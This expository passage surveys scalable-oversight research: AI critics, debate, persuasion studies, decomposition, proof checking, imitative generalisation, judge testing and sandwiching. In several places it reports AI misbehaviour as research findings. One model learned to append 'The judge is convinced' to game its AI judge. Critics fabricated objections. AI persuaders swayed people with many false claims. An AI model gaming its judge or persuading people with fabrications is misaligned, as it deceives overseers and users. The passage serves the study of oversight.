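A critique gives the judge a specific claim to check. In one biology video, the narrator says that DNA replicates in prophase I, a stage of cell division, but replication happens before that stage. Twelve people with teaching experience rated the video, and all accepted the explanation as essentially correct. EduPanel, an AI system, flagged the mistake, and anyone with a textbook could then confirm it.

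In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested how well these experts could use the system's comments. The experts rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on each of ten criteria. They then saw EduPanel's score and reasons for each rating, recorded how much they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers had altered some of EduPanel's scores by at least two points, and they analysed 26 of these planted errors. The experts knew that EduPanel could be wrong, but not that the researchers had planted errors.

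The experts disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with correct AI scores 10% of the time. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. They also noticed excessive praise more often (51%) than excessive criticism (40%).

The planted errors seldom made the experts' own ratings worse. The experts saw a planted error for 312 ratings and revised 21% of them. Of those revisions, 17% moved towards the error and away from the reference score, which is about 11 ratings, or 4% of the 312. When the AI's score was correct, the experts made a helpful revision to about 16% of their ratings. They often left a rating alone even when they recognised a planted error, which is sensible if they had rated the video correctly the first time.

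On the scores that the researchers hadn't altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw EduPanel's comments. No group rated the videos twice without the AI, so some of this improvement may have come from practice. The reference scores also came from a researcher who had seen the AI's comments. With references based only on the experts' first ratings, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

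An AI critic can also invent problems. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used AI models as judges, critics fabricated objections at rates of 0.8–1.7% on one benchmark and 3.0–10.7% on programming contest problems. Critics may still be worth having, because these judges mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. In 14 of the 20 conditions, at least 70% of the judges' errors were of this kind.

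Letting a model reply to criticism can help the judge deal with a bad objection. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training one model to solve problems while another criticised its answers. The normal AI judge saw only the answer and the critique. Training with a deliberately weakened judge that also saw a reply gave nearly the same accuracy. Without a critic, the model learned to add remarks such as "The judge is convinced" to its answers.

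### Debate between advocates

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and respond to each other, and then a judge decides which answer is right. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. To help a judge choose between candidates, each system would argue for one candidate's answer to a disputed case.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) recount in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that, in the first experiments with human judges, short debates between people did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy on hard reading questions. Later work found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when GPT-4, a language model, replaced them.

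Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had much more success with AI debaters. Human judges answered questions about science fiction stories without reading them. The debaters could read and quote the stories, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. Judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half of the time, and 88% with a debate. In an earlier study, people who could read the stories scored 89% on similar questions, so the debates made up for nearly all of the missing information.

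The verified quotations gave the judges something to check. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, an advocate for the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer is right. The judges' most common mistakes came when the advocate for the right answer argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic, with weaker AI models in place of human judges. On every task, the judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned to a random side. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On the other tasks, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability, debate helped little or not at all, so it seems to make up for missing information more easily than for missing skill.

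More recent work with people suggests the same. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people judge claims about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. The debaters had no source text to quote. The researchers recruited people so that about half started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. The table compares this study with those of Khan and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues, which also used human judges. In Recchia and colleagues' study, half of the participants read an argument for each answer before talking with the model.

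| Study | One adviser | Arguments for both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, with verified quotations | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Recchia and colleagues | 55% → 69% | 55% → 73% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

Carro and colleagues' debate group improved significantly, but it started ten percentage points below the group with one adviser, so the final scores of 58% and 49% are probably a fairer comparison than the gains. Recchia and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from showing both arguments, but in an exploratory analysis, the arguments improved accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong. Those questions distinguish a candidate that shares the model's mistakes from one that doesn't.

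If the judge's errors are independent, choosing between two candidates would take 16 labels at the 88% accuracy in Khan and colleagues' study and about 400 at the 58% accuracy in Carro and colleagues' study. A difference this large suggests that verified evidence matters more than the debate format.

Carro and colleagues found that combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Having the judges discuss the debate afterwards didn't improve accuracy further. Because correcting one belief might correct others, the researchers also tested some people on a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on these claims was 58%, which wasn't significantly better than chance, so it is unclear whether a debate about one disputed case would improve a judge's answers on others.

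Replacing the person with a weaker AI judge could do harm. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised one model's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but another's fell from 85% to 79% after debate, though the fall wasn't statistically significant.

Debate can also lead to systematic errors. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports on debates in which one side's case contained a bias, such as wordiness. Of 188 judges who didn't base their decision on inconsistencies in the debate, 119 (63%) chose the biased side. Only 2 of the 8 who did look for inconsistencies chose it. Judges who alluded to a bias in their comments chose the biased side about as often as those who didn't, so noticing a bias may not be enough to resist it.

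### What persuasion experiments imply for debate

AI systems can now be more persuasive than human experts, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. On questions of British policy, AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. In another experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

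The AI systems seem to be more persuasive because they make more factual claims. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate (r = 0.05).

So a judge who relies on one AI adviser probably won't notice if it argues for the wrong candidate with a stream of false claims. But Hackenburg and colleagues had only one persuader in each conversation, so nobody was there to rebut the claims. They also measured changes of opinion on policy, where there is often no agreed right answer, rather than errors of fact.

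Persuasive skill can help the judge in a debate, because the debater arguing for the truth has it too. In Khan and colleagues' tests, AI judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. The debaters could cite verified quotations, so the result may not hold for debates without them.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results also support limiting how much each side can write. When they held an AI system to human speed and message length, it persuaded people no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Khan and colleagues capped each debate at 900 words, and Carro and colleagues capped each turn at 100 words. Such limits stop an advocate from winning just by writing more, but they leave less room to explain a complicated truth.

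### Splitting a comparison into smaller ones

A judge can sometimes settle a large disagreement by checking one small part of it. Suppose two accounting programs give different totals for a list of 1,024 payments. The judge can ask each program for a subtotal for each half of the list instead of adding up all the payments. If each program's subtotals add up to its total, the subtotals must differ for at least one half. The judge picks a half where they differ and splits it in the same way. After ten rounds, the difference is narrowed to a single payment, which the judge can look up.

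*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits of a debate that a judge has to inspect to decide a yes-or-no question correctly. It finds that very few bits can be enough, even for complex problems. The result applies to precisely defined functions and doesn't cover judges who misread the bits they inspect.

Many comparisons can't be divided this way. If two models disagree about whether a novel is original, repeatedly halving the disagreement won't lead to a fact that the judge can look up. Even a technical argument may have too many steps to check, and the two sides may not know which one is wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

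The legal system has long divided decisions into separate requirements, and *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested whether AI could help people check them. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a claim. In a debt case, the reviewer must verify details such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. In a human study (n = 204), an AI assistant made people faster and more accurate. They relied on it too much at times but caught most of its mistakes. People with the assistant did better than the assistant alone, which did better than unaided people.

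This is encouraging evidence that AI can help with small, factual questions. It doesn't show how much people gain from splitting a judgment into such questions, because those without the assistant also checked the requirements one by one. The law already specified which requirements mattered. A judge choosing between two learned hypotheses may have no such list, and if an AI system writes one, it could leave out the point on which the hypotheses differ.

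### Machine-checked proof

For mathematics and some programs, a computer can do the checking. A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof, however long, so the judge doesn't have to follow the argument. They only have to decide whether the statement the proof establishes is the one they wanted.

A proof can still mislead the judge if the statement it proves leaves something out. Suppose a program is supposed to sort a list, and it comes with a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list also meets this condition. The statement needs to add that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. A judge can spot this omission in a line or two much more easily than they could test every possible list, but if they overlook it, the proof will reliably support the wrong candidate.

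This kind of help is available only when someone can write down exactly what the task requires. Nobody has a formal definition of a cow that a computer could apply to photographs, which is why people train classifiers.

### Writing the hypotheses out

Another approach is to write each hypothesis in a form that people can read and rate for plausibility. Paul Christiano proposed this, and Beth Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. It addresses the problem that people can train a model only on questions they can answer, while the model may have learned much more than they know.

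In *imitative generalisation*, the hypothesis is a text, z, which could be anything from a sentence to a library of notes. The method looks for the text with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is how plausible people find the text before they consult the training data. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that a person who has the text would assign to the correct label yᵢ for example xᵢ. People can't label millions of examples, so a model learns to imitate the answers they would give with the text. Once the search has found the best text, the model uses it to answer new questions in the same way.

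For the cows and camels, one text might describe the animals' bodies, and another might describe cows as the animals on grass. If both predict the training labels equally well, the sums are equal and the text with the higher P(z) is chosen. People know that a cow on a beach is still a cow, so they would rate the first text much higher, even without seeing photographs of cows on beaches.

The text also determines the predictions, which is an advantage over asking a model to explain itself. A model that predicts well and separately writes a plausible explanation may not be using that explanation. Here, a misleading text would lead to bad predictions, because the predictions come from imitating a person who relies on the text.

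However, a small difference in fit can outweigh a large difference in plausibility. Suppose people consider the text about bodies 99 times as plausible as the text about grass. Some of the animals are partly hidden, so a person using the text about bodies gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 on average, compared with 0.99 for someone using the text about grass. Over 1,000 photographs, this difference favours the text about grass by (0.99 / 0.98)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 26,000 to one. After accounting for plausibility, the text about grass is still favoured by about 260 to one. To prevent this, people would have to rate it as far less plausible, or the search would have to find a better description of the animals.

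A bigger problem is that a useful hypothesis may be too large to read. A text containing everything a powerful model had learned about the world might make millions of claims. At one minute per claim, a person reading for eight hours each working day would need more than eight years to read one million. AI assistants could summarise the text, search it for mistakes or debate its weakest parts. People could also judge whether each proposed change makes the text more or less plausible, without rating the whole text.

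This works only if people can judge the plausibility of the whole by judging its pieces separately. Two claims may each be reasonable but contradict each other, and a million claims form about 500 billion pairs. Some contradictions may appear only when many claims are considered together. Barnes describes imitative generalisation as a research proposal rather than an algorithm, partly because such questions remain open. If the judge can't read the text and relies on AI assistants to find its flaws, the result depends on whether the assistants can reduce each flaw to something small enough for a person to check.

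## Testing the judge and acting without a clear choice

The number of answers that a choice needs depends on p, the judge's chance of being right on a disputed case. The real comparisons can't reveal p, because nobody knows their right answers. But whoever runs the process can mix in comparisons that have known answers, without telling the judge which ones they are, much as Dong and colleagues planted errors in EduPanel's scores. The test has five steps:

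1. Collect comparisons that have known answers and are as hard as the real ones.
2. Shuffle them in with the real comparisons.
3. Measure the judge's accuracy on them, how accuracy varies with the judge's stated confidence, and how often different judges agree.
4. Work out the range of values of p that fits the score, and use the lowest one to set the number of real comparisons.
5. If the lowest value is one half or less, don't rely on the judge's choice.

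Suppose a judge gets 32 of 40 known comparisons right. The estimate of p is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 90%. To keep the risk of picking the wrong one of two candidates to 1%, the Hoeffding bound requires 26 labels if p is 80% but 103 if p is 65%, so 103 is the safer number. The chance that p lies below the interval is about 2.5%, so the total risk could be as much as 3.5%.

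A longer test narrows the range. If the judge gets 128 of 160 right, the lower end rises to about 73% and the bound requires only 44 labels. This saves 59 real comparisons per choice but takes 120 more test comparisons, so it reduces the total only if the same judge will make at least three such choices. On a 40-comparison test, a judge must get at least 27 right for the lower end to exceed one half. With exactly 27 right, the lower end is about 52% and the bound requires 5,757 labels, so a narrow pass is of little practical use.

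Stated confidence can be much higher than accuracy. Bowman and colleagues combined the answers of four people who had each questioned an AI model, giving more weight to confident answers. The combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of 100 exam questions and 89 of 100 questions about short stories, but only 81% and 88% of those answers were right. Keeping only the most confident answers would have raised accuracy by two or three percentage points.

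Agreement between judges shows whether their mistakes are independent. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent, should agree on 68% of two-choice questions. If they agree on 90%, they share three quarters of their mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for how many independent judges a group is worth:

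effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the two judges who agree on 90% of questions, ρ is about 0.69 and the effective number of judges is about 1.2.

However, agreement can't show that the judges are right. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are the same as if the answer were that much better. The known answers supply the outside information needed to detect the error.

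### When the known cases mislead

The known comparisons usually can't be a sample of the real ones. If an expert could correctly answer 40 of the real disputed cases, those answers would probably settle the choice without the judge. The known comparisons therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as classifiers that researchers deliberately trained on flawed data, or past cases that someone has since investigated.

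Such cases tend to be easier than the real ones, because easy cases are more likely to have known answers. The vault's owner could test a judge on past thefts that came to light, but the undiscovered ones probably involved better fakes. A judge might score 80% on the known cases but have a p of 40% on the real ones. At that p, 103 labels would almost always favour the wrong candidate.

It is easy to check whether judges take longer or disagree more often on the real comparisons than on those with known answers. If they do, the known comparisons are probably too easy. But these checks can miss a systematic error, because judges may make it quickly, confidently and unanimously, as when everyone mistakenly sees a diamond on the pedestal. The best protection is to include known cases that would cause the same error, though someone has to anticipate that error first.

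Sometimes no single expert knows the full answer, but specialists can rule out some options. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial answers, and the same method could work for a judge. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the judge is wrong, there is a one in three chance that the specialist has ruled out the judge's answer. So if specialists rule out 10% of the judge's answers, the judge is wrong about 30% of the time.

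### Sandwiching

*Sandwiching* checks whether the whole process ends with the intended hypothesis, which a test of single answers doesn't show. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposes choosing a task at which an AI model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less skilled group tries to get good results from the model, using any help except the experts'. The experts then check the results. For example, people who can't program might oversee a model that writes short functions, or people who speak only English might oversee one that translates into French.

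To apply this to learned hypotheses, experts would prepare sets of candidates in which they know the intended one. Non-experts would choose from each set with the help of explanations, clips or an AI assistant, and the experts would count the correct choices. Each completed choice is only one trial, so the test could require many comparisons. Forty trials of 103 comparisons each would take 4,120.

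Bowman and colleagues ran the first small experiment of this kind, using multiple-choice questions instead of candidates. Their results give some idea of how close non-experts can come to expert performance when they have help.

| Questions | People alone | Model alone | People with the model | Experts (published estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised exams | 57.2% | 57.2% | 75.4% | 90.0% |
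| Short stories, with a five-minute limit | 48.6% | 59.2% | 76.8% | 93.5% |

Help from the model closed a little over half of the gap on both tasks. But only five people worked on each task, and the researchers excluded one from each group who had done much better than the others without help. The study also used an answer key in place of the experts. The most important departure from Cotra's design was that participants saw the right answer after every question, so they never had to decide for themselves whether their method was good enough to rely on, as someone choosing between candidates must.

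Recchia and colleagues argue that a method of oversight should also beat accepting the AI system's answers. They cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They also expect people's advantage from knowing things the model doesn't to shrink as models improve.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent sandwiching experiment that replaced most of the people. Its system helps non-experts specify a website by breaking the job into small multiple-choice and ranking questions. With GPT-5, the system met 67% of the intended requirements, compared with 50% for an ordinary conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain was smaller, from 57% to 62%, and a coding tool that asked no questions reached 60%.

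In the main tests, one language model played the user and another did the experts' checking, although Zhou and colleagues also ran smaller tests with people. The simulated user had a full description of the desired website. Real users often haven't decided many of the details, so the main results are weak evidence of how well the questions would work for them.

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using sandwiching or related oversight methods in production. Sandwiching needs experts who can recognise the right choice. When no human can judge a difference, sandwiching can at most provide evidence from easier tasks.

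### When no candidate is right

When people must choose between two wrong hypotheses, one of them still wins. For example, if people consistently prefer "go to the right" to "go to the wall", their votes look the same as if "go to the right" were the intended hypothesis. Adding a "none of these" option lets them reject both.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add this option to the standard model of how people choose, in order to train reward models for language models. They set the reward R to zero at the point where a person would be indifferent between accepting a response and rejecting everything. Then

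P(person picks i) = exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(Rⱼ))

P(person picks "none of these") = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(Rⱼ))

The sums run over all the responses on offer. The table applies these formulas to two pairs of options, A and B.

| Rewards of A and B | A wins a forced choice | A, with "none" available | B, with "none" available | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 88% | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| −2 and −4 | 88% | 12% | 2% | 87% |

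A forced choice depends only on the difference between the rewards, which is 2 in both rows, so it can't show whether the chosen option is good or only the better of two bad ones.

Having more options makes it more likely that a bad one will pass. Rho and Lee had a small language model write continuations of film reviews, then used a reward model to pick the best one and classify it as acceptable or not. The number of unacceptable continuations that passed rose from 104 with one continuation per review to 210 with 32. If each bad option independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 32 bad options passes is 81%.

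A stricter threshold cut the mistakes from 210 to 63, but it also cut the share of acceptable continuations that passed from 95.4% to 65.7%. The choices used for training came from a program that added random noise to another model's scores. The experiment therefore shows what happens if people choose as the formula predicts, but not whether they would reject a poor set of options.

A test of the judge should include many comparisons with no right option, to measure how often the judge accepts a wrong one. Even if a judge correctly rejects all the options in ten such comparisons, the true rate of false acceptance could still be as high as about 26%.

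The judge also needs an "I can't tell" option, separate from "none of these". Zhou and colleagues' system lets users answer that they don't know or don't care. If the judge rejects every option, that is a reason to produce more candidates. A judge who can't tell needs a clearer question or more help, and one who doesn't care may have found a difference that is safe to ignore. These answers also leave fewer usable labels. If the judge can't tell in 40% of cases, getting 103 usable labels takes about 172 comparisons.

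When each case has only two possible answers, one of two disagreeing candidates must be right, so "none of these" makes no sense as an answer for a single case. The totals can still show that neither candidate is the intended hypothesis. If a judge is right at least 65% of the time, a candidate that is always right should match about 67 or more of 103 labels, and would match as few as 55 only about 1% of the time. A winner with 55 matches therefore suggests that neither candidate is the intended one, or that the judge is less accurate on the real cases than on the known ones.

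### When nobody has settled the intention

Some disputed cases have no right answer yet. Armstrong gives the example of liberty, a concept that may not extend unambiguously to situations unlike those in which people learned the word. He also describes a child who learns to be well behaved and later discovers that being lawful and being good can conflict. The praise the child received fits both ideas, and the parents may never have decided which they meant.

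The formulas for the number of labels treat every disagreement as an error. Suppose 55% of people think a certain law restricts liberty and 45% think it doesn't. With 922 answers from randomly chosen people, the majority view would win at least 99% of the time. That would establish which view is more common, but not that the other 45% had made a mistake.

Tests with known answers can't cover such cases. Sandwiching can give a false result if experts and non-experts hold different values, because the experts will mark the non-experts' choice as wrong even though nobody has misunderstood anything.

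Judges may disagree because they lack information or because the intention behind the task is unsettled, and better evidence can help distinguish the two. If they disagree about an X-ray for lack of information, a better scan should mostly bring them to agree. If they still disagree when they have the same facts and understand each other's reasons, the people responsible for the task probably have to make a decision. They can then train the system on it, as long as they record it as a decision and not as a finding from the data. Until they decide, the system needs a way to act while several candidate hypotheses remain.

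### Acting on several candidates

The simplest fallback is to act only where the candidates agree and leave the other cases to people. The system then gives no answer on the cases that made it necessary to choose between candidates. In the chest X-ray example, those cases include the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. The number of unanswered cases also grows with the number of candidates, because a single bad candidate can block an answer on which all the others agree.

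Agreement between candidates is also weaker evidence than it seems. If all of them have learned to recognize cows by looking for grass, they will agree that a cow on a beach isn't a cow. Afrin and Shihab's formula for judges also applies to candidates. If the average correlation between their errors is 0.5, no number of candidates is worth more than two independent ones. In Afrin and Shihab's tests of real reward models, a group of four was worth about 1.5 independent models. On a set of mathematics problems, groups of five chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did. More complex ways of weighting the models gave no clear improvement over a plain average, and none of these methods can remove an error that all the models share.

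An agent can also try to satisfy every candidate. ACE's prudent agent did this by averaging two reward functions, but an average can let an agent ignore one of them. Suppose the candidates are "make people happy" and "make videos of happy people", and each unit of effort produces either one happy person or two videos. With 100 units, the average is highest when the agent produces 200 videos and no happy people. Adding the logarithms of the two rewards avoids this, because the logarithm falls without limit as either reward approaches zero. The agent would then split its effort equally, producing 50 happy people and 100 videos.

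Half of that effort goes to a goal that nobody wanted. If twenty equally weighted candidate goals competed for effort in the same way, the intended one would get only 5%. The method therefore suits goals that hardly compete, such as reaching the coin and reaching the wall.

The system could also wait and ask again when a disputed case comes up. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention work by Trinh and others on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and can ask an expert, at a cost, what to do. If q is the chance that the system's preferred candidate is wrong, r the chance that the expert is right, L the loss from a wrong action and c the cost of asking, then asking is worthwhile when

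c < (q − (1 − r)) L

With q at 20%, r at 95% and L at 100, asking is worthwhile if it adds a loss of no more than 15. If the expert is right only 75% of the time, asking is worse than acting even if it adds no loss of its own. Asking also takes time, which a car in the middle of merging doesn't have. A system that asks only when its candidates disagree will never ask about an error they all share.

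The last fallback is to train further on disputed cases, using the adversary that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose. Their method is *minimax regret*, where regret is how far the agent's reward falls short of the best possible on a level. They prove that if an agent's worst regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average reward after deployment will be within ε of the best possible, whatever mix of the available levels it meets.

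Real training methods only approximate this. In two of the three simulated mazes, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were disputed. When the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method worked with 1% of levels disputed, and some worked with fewer. These methods failed when disputed levels were so rare that the adversary hardly ever found one. However, methods whose adversary could edit levels to create disputed ones sometimes succeeded even when the training set had none.

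Bad estimates of regret were another problem. In a maze with keys and chests, one method treated the highest reward achieved so far on a level as the maximum possible. It did worse than ordinary training because agents rarely did well enough on the disputed levels to show how much reward was possible.

Minimax regret still requires a good judge. If a person supplies the reward on the disputed levels, an agent that pursues the intended goal will seem to have high regret wherever that person is wrong. The adversary will then choose those levels, and training on them will push the agent towards the person's mistake.
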